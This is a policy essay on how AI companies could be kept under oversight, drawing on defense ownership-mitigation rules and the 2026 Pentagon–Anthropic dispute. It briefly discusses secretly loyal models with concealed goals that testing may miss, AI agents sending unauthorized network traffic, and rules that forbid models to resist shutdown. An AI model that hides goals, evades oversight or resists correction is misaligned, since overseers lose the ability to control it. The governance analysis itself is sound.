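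A coup would also be harder if several companies had similar models, because people could use another company's model to resist the plotters. In the UK's cyberattack tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came close to Anthropic's Mythos, which suggests that no company had a decisive lead in that skill. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry that the leading company could widen its lead once AI systems did most of the research. They propose sharing the strongest models, but that would also give more people the chance to steal or misuse them.

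A company could train its models to refuse to help with a coup, but its rules may also forbid them to resist being corrected or shut down. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that Microsoft's draft code for its models forbids them to resist correction or shutdown, and that Anthropic forbids its models to resist shutdown. Such rules make it easier to stop a model that goes wrong, but they also mean that a controller could retrain a model that refused and ask again. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept such rules for models, and ask who has the power to correct or shut down a model and who answers for using that power.

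Ownership insulation deals with only part of this danger. Proxy holders could stop an investor from ordering the company to build a secretly loyal system. They would do little about a chief executive who acted without telling them. They might also be a poor defense against a president, because the government approves them. Splitting purchases among several suppliers would help in all of these cases, but it does not depend on who votes a company's shares.

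### Few rules cover what companies do with their own models

A coup of this kind would probably begin with a model that the public had never seen. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a study from the safety organization Apollo Research, examines "internal deployment", defined as making an AI system available only to the organization that developed it. The study concludes that the governance of such use "appears absent", but acknowledges that very little is publicly known about it, so some companies may have had rules that they did not publish.

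An internal model may have fewer safeguards than the public version and more permission to act on the company's computers. Its most valuable use may be AI research. If it helped the company build a better model, which then helped build the next one, a small lead could become a large one. Stix and colleagues think that companies in such a race would have reason to release less, and that a company could accumulate power without outsiders detecting it.

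A review of more than 20 passed and proposed laws in the United States and the European Union found that in most of them, the word "deploy" could be read to include internal use. A few definitions include it explicitly. Regulators might therefore have more authority than they appear to, if they chose to use it and courts agreed.

The study recommends that each AI company decide which employees may use its strongest internal models and for what, and that it set up a board to oversee those decisions. This board would resemble the radar maker's government security committee in form. But it would police the AI company's own staff, including those authorized to be on site, rather than contact between a company and its parent.

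California has since partly filled the gap. Its 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The law defines catastrophic risk by deaths, injuries and property damage from events such as a cyberattack or the release of a biological weapon, so it probably wouldn't cover a founder who secretly used a model to win elections.

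The companies have also promised outside evaluators more access. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company in September 2026 to giving evaluators permanent access equal to an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed to do the same. This should make misuse easier to discover, though Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that the evaluators can warn but cannot stop anything. Even employees can miss what is happening, as when OpenAI's engineers saw unauthorized network traffic from AI agents in May 2026 but did not understand its significance until an audit in July.

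### Secrecy can hide misuse

The defense system handles sensitive matters by limiting who knows about them. The radar maker's annual report goes to DCSA, and only cleared directors sit on its security committee. This approach is suited to keeping information from getting out. If the danger is misuse, it excludes people who might have raised the alarm, including journalists, customers, competitors and most of the company's own staff.

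Suppose officials and a chief executive agreed to use a model to monitor critics of the government, and the officials classified the project. An engineer who objected could not lawfully describe the project to a newspaper. The engineer could complain to an inspector general or to certain members of Congress, but the public would depend on those people to act. It can be hard to find out even whether an ownership safeguard exists. Two senators, for example, had to ask whether SpaceX was under a mitigation agreement.

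AI companies need some secrecy, because publishing their security arrangements would help thieves. Rosenbacke and colleagues sensibly suggest that a company record every consequential decision about its models, including who made it and who objected. A supervisor would read the full record, and the public would see a summary. The record's contents could be classified, but not its existence. The public would then at least know that someone had made a decision and whether anyone had challenged it.

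### When the overseer wants the models for itself

Under the defense rules, the government has good reason to oversee the safeguards. It wants to keep the radar's design from a foreign power, and so do the Americans who run the company. An official who weakened the safeguards would harm the government's own interests.

The same official might gain a lot from controlling a frontier model. The model could help an administration watch its opponents, or fight with fewer soldiers and so fewer people who might refuse an order. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar include heads of state among those who might stage an AI-enabled coup. Yet an arrangement copied from the defense rules would let one government department approve the people who hold the company's votes.

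The department would also have influence over outside directors and proxy holders afterward, because they need security clearances. Since *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), courts have generally declined to second-guess decisions to deny or revoke a clearance, so an administration could push out a stubborn proxy holder by revoking theirs. That would abuse the program, and there is no sign that DCSA has done it. The government would rarely have a motive to do this to a radar maker, but a 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic showed how far its interests can diverge from an AI company's.

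### What the Pentagon demanded from Anthropic

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how DCSA gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

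Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the limits.

In the fall of 2025, while they were discussing a new military platform, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that Congress had written the surveillance laws before anyone knew what AI could do with information about Americans. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department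 to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI services contract.

A question about a military operation added to the mistrust. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) cites media reports that Anthropic had raised concerns with the contractor Palantir about Claude's role in the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon, wrote that the episode created doubts about whether Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

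Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep dangerous suppliers out of sensitive government systems. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make the company provide Claude without restrictions, which would treat Anthropic as essential even though the first threat treated it as a danger to national security.

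Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defense, and signed the formal designation on March 3. On the morning of March 4, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

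### Two designations and two rulings

The Pentagon had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. It won in one and lost in the other.

| Question | Federal district court in California, August 27 | Federal appeals court in Washington, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Which law did the Pentagon use? | Section 3252, which Congress passed out of concern about attacks on military systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
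| Who can be a risk? | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever the motive |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish Anthropic for criticizing it publicly | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair chance to respond? | No, the government should have heard it first | Yes, the need for speed justified a hearing afterward |
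| What happened to the designation? | The court set it aside | The court upheld it by two votes to one |

The judges also considered different stages in a model's life. In California, Judge Rita Lin focused on models that the Pentagon had already installed. Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down these models, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested each new one before using it. The government backed away from its claim that the company had a backdoor, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government's remaining argument was that officials could not trust Anthropic, a distrust they based partly on the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

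In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit majority was more concerned about the next version of Claude than the current one. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority observed that the Pentagon could not use models that "remain trapped in amber", and that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior whenever it trains a new model. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, found that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might use that training to block military uses (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

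This is a version of the fear of hidden loyalty in which the supplier is the suspect. The majority is right that training gives a supplier this power, but every AI supplier has it. The experiments with concealed goals suggest that testing might not expose its use. The majority did not need evidence that Anthropic planned to deceive anyone, because it read the law as one that "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

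Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law covered deliberate, deceptive subversion, not a company openly enforcing limits the government disliked. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat.

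The two rulings can both stand because the laws define a risk differently, and the majority in Washington said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. The Pentagon may therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and may bar contractors from using it in defense work. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the move was nearly complete for classified work by September 11. Other parts of the government had stayed interested in Anthropic. News reports in the court record said the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had started using Mythos in the spring.

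On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not announced a decision by November 20, when Morse discussed the petition in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026). Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

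### Who should set the limits on military use?

The case for the government begins with the fact that voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's founders or trustees. A radar maker does not choose which aircraft the Air Force may track, and many people would be alarmed if it tried. Anyone troubled by Elon Musk's refusal to extend Starlink to Crimea has reason to be troubled by an AI company that decides which wars its model may be used in.

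Commanders also have a practical need to know in advance that their equipment will work. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy, but even having to call for an exception would be a serious problem during an attack.

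Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, develop this concern into a general theory. They point out that a supplier can affect military decisions, even without bad intent, by restricting, updating or withdrawing a model. They propose that the state own the software that sets the rules, keeps the logs and requires human approval, and that it treat each company's model as a replaceable part. The proposal is theoretical and untested. It would protect the government's authority without forcing any company to drop its terms, since the Pentagon could switch to another model.

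Defenders of supplier limits can reply that Anthropic never claimed a right to the Pentagon's business. It stated its terms openly and offered to leave. Its engineers also know where Claude fails, so a refusal to sell it for lethal autonomous warfare is partly a warning that it might kill the wrong people.

The phrase "all lawful uses" also offers limited reassurance, because the executive branch is the first to interpret the law for itself, often in secret, and a court may not consider the question for years. The Pentagon's spokesman said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, Anthropic's two prohibitions would have restricted the military very little. The Pentagon answers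 that it should not need a company's permission even for things it has no plans to do.

The coup argument is another reason for suppliers to keep some limits. If AI systems replace the soldiers and officials who might have refused an unlawful order, a company's refusal could be one of the few checks left. But it would be a weak check, because it depends on the company's leaders having good judgment and no ambitions of their own.

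The government has the better case for choosing its suppliers, and even Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to pick another one. The case for its further measures is much weaker. Cutting a company off from every defense contractor, including for civilian work, goes well beyond finding a model with acceptable terms. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, and other companies will have noticed how much refusing the government could cost them.

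If proxy holders approved by DCSA had held Anthropic's votes that February, Hegseth could have argued that refusing the clause breached their duty to the US national interest. His own department would have made the final decision on what the agreement meant. The founders, who wanted to keep the two prohibitions, would have had no votes to support directors who agreed with them.

DCSA might have been more patient. It vetted Anthropic for 18 months and cleared it while the company's restrictions were in force, so it evidently did not regard them as disqualifying. But DCSA answers to the defense secretary, Hegseth, who designated Anthropic a supply chain risk seven days after giving Amodei his deadline.

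## Does the model work for a company that lives on commercial customers and investors?

The defense program relies on the threat of lost contracts to make companies accept mitigation agreements and comply with them. That threat alone would have put little pressure on Anthropic, because nearly all of its money comes from customers other than the Pentagon. When the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop its restrictions, it threatened much more than the company's contract.

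Losing its clearance could end the radar maker's business. A lawyer quoted in Financier Worldwide's *Best defence* (2025) lists the risks as lost government contracts, exclusion from other opportunities, and revoked clearances for both the company and its staff. Few civilian customers want a military radar, and skilled engineers would soon leave for a competitor that still had work. The foreign parent would then own a company worth much less, so it also has a reason to respect the agreement.

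### How much revenue is at stake?

The Pentagon's 2025 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were each worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's agreement was for two years, so it averaged at most $100 million a year.

Anthropic's revenue run rate, which scales up roughly a month of sales to a full year, was about $81 billion at the end of October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

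A Pentagon agreement worth $100 million a year would equal about 0.12 percent of Anthropic's annual sales or 0.2 percent of OpenAI's. If the Pentagon spent the whole $200 million in one year, those figures would be only 0.25 and 0.4 percent. Anthropic now takes in more than $200 million a day, and OpenAI takes in that much in about a day and a half.

The agreement mattered more when Anthropic signed it. The company's run rate was about $5 billion in August 2025, so $100 million would have been 2 percent of its sales. Federal agencies would have to spend about $16 billion a year with Anthropic today to be as important to it as they are to SpaceX.

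Anthropic has also shown that it can survive without the Pentagon and other government customers. Despite President Trump's February order to federal agencies, the company took in about $16.2 billion in the first half of 2026 and $17 billion in the third quarter. It might have grown faster without the dispute. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that the company told investors it "may experience material revenue losses" from the government's actions.

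So an AI company's controllers would probably not give up their votes to keep a contract this size. The percentages don't account for sales to the military through other contractors, the possibility of much larger orders later, or the government's power over the company's private customers.

### Pressure through other customers

About 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through marketplaces run by cloud providers, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). The marketplaces bill customers and pass the money on to Anthropic after taking a fee. That revenue was about $14.6 billion, nearly 200 times what the Pentagon agreement could bring in over nine months.

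Amazon, Google and Microsoft all distribute Anthropic's models and sell cloud services to the military. If Defense Secretary Hegseth had been able to enforce his announced ban on military contractors doing business with Anthropic, the three companies might have had to choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

The government can also stop the sale of a product, as it did with the June export order. Even an action that a court later overturns can do damage. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the Pentagon dispute could lead customers to delay purchases, cancel them or demand extra protection in their contracts, however the litigation ends.

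These powers would be hard to use for supervising an owner. Congress created them for other purposes, and if the government used the same threats to demand that the founders hand their votes to proxy holders, the dispute would probably end up in court, as the Pentagon's designations did.

The penalties are also too severe for ordinary breaches. If the radar maker failed to report a few meetings with its parent, DCSA could press it to improve, and both sides would know that contracts were at risk. But officials would be reluctant to shut down a model that banks and hospitals use every day over the same breach. The AI company would know that and might not take the threat seriously.

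The government may also depend on the company. Wei and Shu use the term "withdrawal leverage" for the bargaining power a supplier has because it might cut off or reprice its model. They suggest that military buyers ask whether a mission could continue if one supplier withdrew or changed its policies. The Pentagon's move away from Claude suggests that it could replace at least that supplier.

The defense rules already include an exception for companies the government badly needs. Under the regulation in the eCFR, a company under FOCI that cannot or will not accept mitigation can receive limited access to classified information in exceptional circumstances. The agency that wants its help must show a compelling need and accept the risk. A frontier AI company with few competitors would be well placed to ask for similar treatment under any ownership rules modeled on these.

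### Independent of whom?

DCSA requires a company under a proxy agreement to be able to survive without its foreign owner, but does not require this of a company under a special security agreement. The difference makes sense because proxy holders are supposed to be able to refuse the owner. They could not do so for long if the British group had to cover the radar maker's wages every month.

The rule allows a company to take some outside money. The radar maker can borrow from American banks and buy parts from other firms. For an AI company, the equivalent test would be whether it could survive if one particular investor or supplier stopped helping it.

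Anthropic could pass that test on cash, because no single shareholder could leave it short of money in the near future. Mowshowitz calculates from its October filing that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, with a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. Its November stock market listing then raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

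But Anthropic has also committed to $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, EconoTimes reports. About $70.7 billion falls due in the year after September 30, 2026, and the company expects the cumulative amount due to reach $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. That leaves an average of about $117 billion a year from October 2027 through 2030. Anthropic's current sales would not cover that, even if it had no other costs.

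Some of the contracts are "take-or-pay", meaning that Anthropic owes a minimum amount even if it uses less computing than that amount covers. This would limit what proxy holders could do. They could refuse an investor who wanted to rush a model to market, but Anthropic would still owe the minimum during the delay. They might then release the model early for the same financial reasons the investor had.

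OpenAI depends more on new investment. Its revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter, but *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) quotes the Wall Street Journal as saying the company "remains far off from profitability". *OpenAI、四半期売上高が初の100億ドル突破、年換算500億ドルに。企業向けAIが牽引* (GameBusiness.jp, 2026), a Japanese trade report, puts the quarter's operating loss at about $10.9 billion. OpenAI therefore had about $2.09 in operating costs for every dollar of revenue, though some of those costs, such as paying staff in shares, do not use cash.

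EconoTimes reports that OpenAI has delayed its stock market listing to 2027 and plans to raise up to $20 billion in the meantime. If all its losses were in cash, $20 billion would cover less than six months of them at the third-quarter rate. OpenAI therefore still needs investors as a group, though it may be able to do without any one of them.

Computing is harder to replace than cash. *Anthropic's S-1*, an analysis by the investment platform Augment, mentions an Amazon cloud commitment of more than $100 billion and a reported contract to buy computing from xAI for $1.25 billion a month. If the report about xAI is correct, Anthropic pays about $15 billion a year to a company that Elon Musk controls. Musk has no stake in Anthropic that an ownership review would find, but he might be able to interrupt some of its work.

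Using several suppliers reduces the risk from each one, and long contracts can protect the buyer from a sudden cutoff. But complete independence isn't realistic. Even Google, which designs its own AI chips, needs other companies to manufacture them.

A regulator could more modestly require that the company be able to keep its most important services running for, say, six months after losing any one investor or supplier. The company would need cash in reserve, spare computing capacity from another provider and a protected copy of its weights outside the first provider's buildings. It could test the plan by moving some customers from one cloud to another, which would show whether it could refuse a demand from its largest supplier without shutting down.

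### Influence without a majority

Several investors have important connections to OpenAI or Anthropic beyond their shares. The table gives the latest published stakes where there are any.

| Investor | Company | Published stake | Other source of influence | Foreign interest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Anthropic | 14.7 percent, projected for the November listing | Supplies computing and sells Anthropic's models | No |
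| Google | Anthropic | 13.7 percent, projected for the November listing | Supplies computing and sells Anthropic's models | No |
| Microsoft | OpenAI | About 27 percent in October 2025 | Supplies computing and has rights to use OpenAI's models | No |
| SoftBank | OpenAI | About 13 percent in November 2026 | Partner in data centers and a Japanese joint venture | Yes |
| MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed fund | OpenAI and Anthropic | No figure in the funding announcements | Helps finance OpenAI's data center project, Stargate | Yes |
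| Qatar Investment Authority | Anthropic | No figure in the funding announcements | Could take part in later fundraising | Yes |

SoftBank has put $64.6 billion into OpenAI. It paid the latest $30 billion in three equal installments, in April, July and October 2026, according to 每经网's *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026), a Chinese business news report. An investor that pays in installments can have more influence than its votes alone give it, especially if the later payments have conditions. When SoftBank agreed in 2025 to invest up to $40 billion, it said it might cut the total to $20 billion if OpenAI did not reorganize by the end of the year. OpenAI had other reasons to reorganize, but the condition gave an outside investor influence over the company's legal structure.

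SoftBank has financial problems of its own. It sold bonds to fund the October installment. *Japanese investor SoftBank Group sinks into losses as company's AI hopes falter* (Kageyama, 2026) reports a loss of about $7 billion for the quarter through September. SoftBank's shares fell as much as 16.58 percent on November 20, according to EconoTimes' *SoftBank Shares Tumble* (2026). An investor under this much strain might push for an early stock market listing or sell its stake to someone less welcome, and a proxy agreement would not prevent the sale.

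If DCSA examined SoftBank's stake, it might require little more than a board resolution for the shares, since the OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors. It could still deal with the money and the business ties separately. For foreign influence that does not come from ownership, the regulation in the eCFR lets the agency change or end contracts, give independent directors special oversight duties, set up an executive security committee, and require proof that the company can survive without foreign money. These measures suit investors in AI companies better than a proxy agreement because they address the source of the influence.

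The Gulf funds are harder to assess. Foreign governments own or back them, which DCSA would take into account, but the funding announcements do not give the size of each fund's stake or the rights that came with it. A prospectus normally has to name only shareholders with more than 5 percent of a class of voting stock, so a fund could invest billions in a company as valuable as Anthropic without having to be named.

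Small investors may have influence because the company hopes they will invest again. WIRED reported in July 2025 on a memo in which Dario Amodei told Anthropic's staff that he would seek Gulf money despite his misgivings. He warned that the prospect of future investment could give these investors soft power and make their later requests harder to refuse. Removing their votes would not remove the influence he described, because it did not depend on votes.

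The American cloud companies probably have more influence than any of the foreign funds. EconoTimes quotes Anthropic as saying that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors." Even without votes, Amazon or Google could offer Anthropic less computing power when a contract came up for renewal, or favor their own models over Anthropic's in their marketplaces.

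Google's latest investment shows how influence can move from shares into other contracts. Google agreed to buy about $10 billion of nonvoting stock alongside Anthropic's listing. If the full purchase would take it over an ownership limit in its contract, Google can buy fewer shares and lend Anthropic the rest through a note. The limit caps Google's ownership without reducing the total amount Google provides.

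Microsoft's contractual rights to OpenAI's models and products are more valuable than its votes. When OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, the companies announced that these rights would last through 2032. Even if proxy holders voted Microsoft's shares, Microsoft could continue using the models under its license. Insulating OpenAI from Microsoft would therefore also require renegotiating the license, and Microsoft would expect compensation.

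### What would the everyday controls demand?

If Anthropic treated Amazon as the radar maker treats its British parent, the proxy rules would require a designated proxy holder to approve each business meeting between the two companies in advance. The companies' engineers have to work together to run models on Amazon's computers, and their sales staff share customers. DCSA's overview of the agreements has a category of "routine business visits" for special security agreements, but not for proxy agreements.

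If 200 Anthropic employees each had two separate meetings a week with Amazon, the company would have to approve about 20,000 meetings a year. At three minutes each, that would take 1,000 hours, or about half a year of full-time work. Proxy holders usually have other duties, and three minutes is too short to consider a request carefully. A security committee could approve some routine meetings in groups, but then nobody would check each one individually.

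The communications plan would have to cover email, phone and video calls, and presumably the chat channels where engineers discuss technical faults. Software can record most of this. Reading it is more expensive, and a company that kept millions of messages without reading them would learn about improper pressure only after something had gone wrong. Requiring approval before a conversation would be worse during an outage, when engineers need to talk immediately.

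Shared services would cause the most trouble. At a defense contractor, these might include payroll or insurance that the parent arranges for the whole group, and the government security committee certifies them where necessary. At Anthropic, the shared service would be the computing that runs its product. The committee would need to establish that Amazon's staff could not read the weights, and that nobody at Amazon was threatening poor service to influence Anthropic's decisions. It would need technical help to establish the first, and the second might depend on private conversations between executives.

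Offices abroad would add work mainly when their staff deal with a company the controls cover. Anthropic's own employees in London would not need approval to meet a British customer with no connection to a controller. OpenAI's staff in Tokyo would have a harder time if the controls covered SoftBank, because the two companies' joint venture requires regular contact. They might also have to wait overnight for an answer from a proxy holder in the United States.

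The best reply to these worries is that the controls apply to only a few organizations. DCSA's visit rules refer to the "foreign investor/affiliates", so the radar maker can meet its other customers without asking a proxy holder for approval. EconoTimes reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September. Almost all of them would be outside the controls, even if foreign. BAE Systems, Inc. already works under such controls with tens of thousands of employees, so size alone does not make the system unworkable.

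The burden would therefore depend on whom the rules counted as a controller. A fund that only provides money might meet the company's executives a few times a year, and recording those meetings would take little effort. A single cloud partner could account for thousands of conversations. Counting "affiliates" could also add many companies to the list of controllers. SoftBank's funds own stakes in many technology companies, some of which presumably buy OpenAI's services. A sensible rule would include companies that SoftBank controls and exclude those in which it has only a small stake.

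The rules would also have to vary by subject. A cloud engineer could discuss a failed cooling system without approval, as long as the company kept a record. A request for private access to a model, a change to its safeguards or an earlier release date would go to an independent director first. These rules would require far fewer approvals than the proxy template, but employees would have to recognize when an ordinary technical conversation had turned into a request from an owner.

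Contact controls offer almost no protection when the controller already runs the company. Musk is SpaceX's chief executive, and Anthropic's founders include its chief executive and president. They talk to staff all day, so requiring approval for each conversation would stop them from doing their jobs. A company could still record their instructions about sensitive matters, such as removing a model's safeguards, and send those instructions to someone these executives could not fire.

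## Can overseers keep pace with a company that releases new models every few months?

The radar maker may spend years developing a radar, so an annual report to DCSA can cover most of what has changed. Anthropic and OpenAI can each replace their best model several times between annual reports. If overseers had to approve every model at the defense program's pace, they would either delay releases or approve models the company had already replaced. But most of the defense program's deadlines apply to decisions about owners and access to secrets, and a new product does not always require one.

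### The defense timetable

Before a company under a special security agreement can see certain classified information, the agency that controls it has 30 days to agree or refuse under the Code of Federal Regulations. If the agency needs to know more, it can use the 30 days to request details and propose a timetable. It must then send an update every 30 days until it decides. The regulation doesn't limit the number of updates, so a difficult case can take much longer than a month.

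Setting up a mitigation agreement also takes time. DCSA does not treat one as final until it has approved the supplementary plans, such as the plan for electronic communications. Anthropic waited 18 months for its facility clearance, although that vetting covered more than ownership. CFIUS has a stricter timetable of 45 days for a review, 45 for an investigation and 15 for a presidential decision, or 105 days in all, but companies often withdraw and resubmit their filings when negotiations need longer.

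Once an agreement is in place, the company reports to DCSA and meets it once a year, and the agreement lasts five years.

Under the regulation, companies also don't have to ask for the same permission repeatedly. An agency's permission can cover one contract, a whole program, or all future access to the same category of information. The company doesn't need new permission from that agency when it renews a contract on unchanged terms or receives a new task under it. DCSA can also revise a supplementary plan without renegotiating the main agreement. The radar maker can therefore improve its software every week without another review of its ownership.

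### How many models would one review have to cover?

The table lists some of the main models that Anthropic and OpenAI released in 2026. It leaves out smaller models and several releases from the summer and fall, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

| Date in 2026 | Company | Model |
|---|---|---|
| February 5 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| February 5 | OpenAI | GPT-5.3-Codex |
| February 17 | Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
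| March 5 | OpenAI | GPT-5.4 |
| April 7 | Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview, for selected organizations |
| April 16 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 |
| April 23 | OpenAI | GPT-5.5 |
| June 9 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 |
| November 9 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 |
| Mid-November | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol |

A 30-day approval that began on February 5 would have ended on March 7. By then, each company had already released another model.

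Between February 5 and June 9, Anthropic made at least five of these announcements, about one every 31 days. At that pace, an annual report would cover about 12 announcements, and a five-year agreement about 60. OpenAI's first three announcements in the table came about five and a half weeks apart, which would mean nine or ten a year.

These numbers are only a rough guide to the overseers' workload. Some releases are cheaper or slightly better versions of an existing model, and checking them might take an afternoon. Others are much more serious. NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) notes that Anthropic limited the release of Mythos Preview because it could find and exploit weaknesses in software. A list of releases would also miss any changes a company makes to a model's safeguards or standing instructions without renaming it.

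### Thirty days of early access

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which invites AI companies to show the government their strongest models early. The order tells agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and lets the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models are "covered frontier models". A participating company gives the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which the company and the government choose together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure. The 30 days therefore end when the partners receive the model, which could be well before the public does.

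The length of this period was disputed. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a draft from May allowed up to 90 days and that some in the industry wanted 14. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) cites a source who said that David Sacks had secured the shorter period and kept the scheme voluntary, while others pushed to make it mandatory.

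If Anthropic had submitted every model it announced that spring, 30-day reviews would have run almost back to back. With 90-day reviews, the government would usually have been reviewing about three Anthropic models at once. Anthropic might still have been able to work on its next model, but the government would have needed enough specialists to test several models from several companies at the same time. The law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advises developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days.

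The White House finished the detailed framework in early August but decided not to publish it. Only participating companies would receive it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). People briefed on the framework told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. During the review, the models would stay in high-security environments, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who used them. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models nearly ready for public release instead of early versions.

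Fortune (2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy research group, who called the secrecy "baffling". The government's tests also receive little outside checking. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a policy proposal, objects that the NSA director has authority over both the standard and the decision on whether a model meets it. It recommends using federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. The proposal acknowledges that this would take more time but considers the delay manageable because the centers already have secure buildings and technical staff.

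It also asks the government to publish criteria for trusted partners. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reports that companies are eager to join that group and that outsiders understand little about it.

The order says it does not authorize a mandatory license for new models, but a company might still hesitate to refuse a government request. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and the Commerce Department had already used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. A source told Axios that the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the framework a "de facto" licensing system.

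Officials can stop a model quickly. The June export order gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, but the government took another 18 days to lift it. Officials need evidence to decide that a model is safe enough to return, but may need only a serious suspicion to stop one in an emergency.

Early access also does nothing to restrain an owner, because the government examines what the model can do and the order does not cover who controls the company. A dominant shareholder could let the NSA test a model in March, then tell staff in April to prepare a version without safeguards.

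### How the government tried to insulate TikTok

TikTok is the best-documented attempt to insulate a fast-changing consumer product from its owner. Its Chinese parent, ByteDance, bought the video app Musical.ly in 2017 and merged it into TikTok in 2018. US officials feared that the Chinese government could force ByteDance to hand over Americans' data or secretly change which videos they saw. In August 2020, President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's US business. ByteDance challenged the order in court, and in 2021 it began negotiating an agreement with CFIUS that would let it keep the business.

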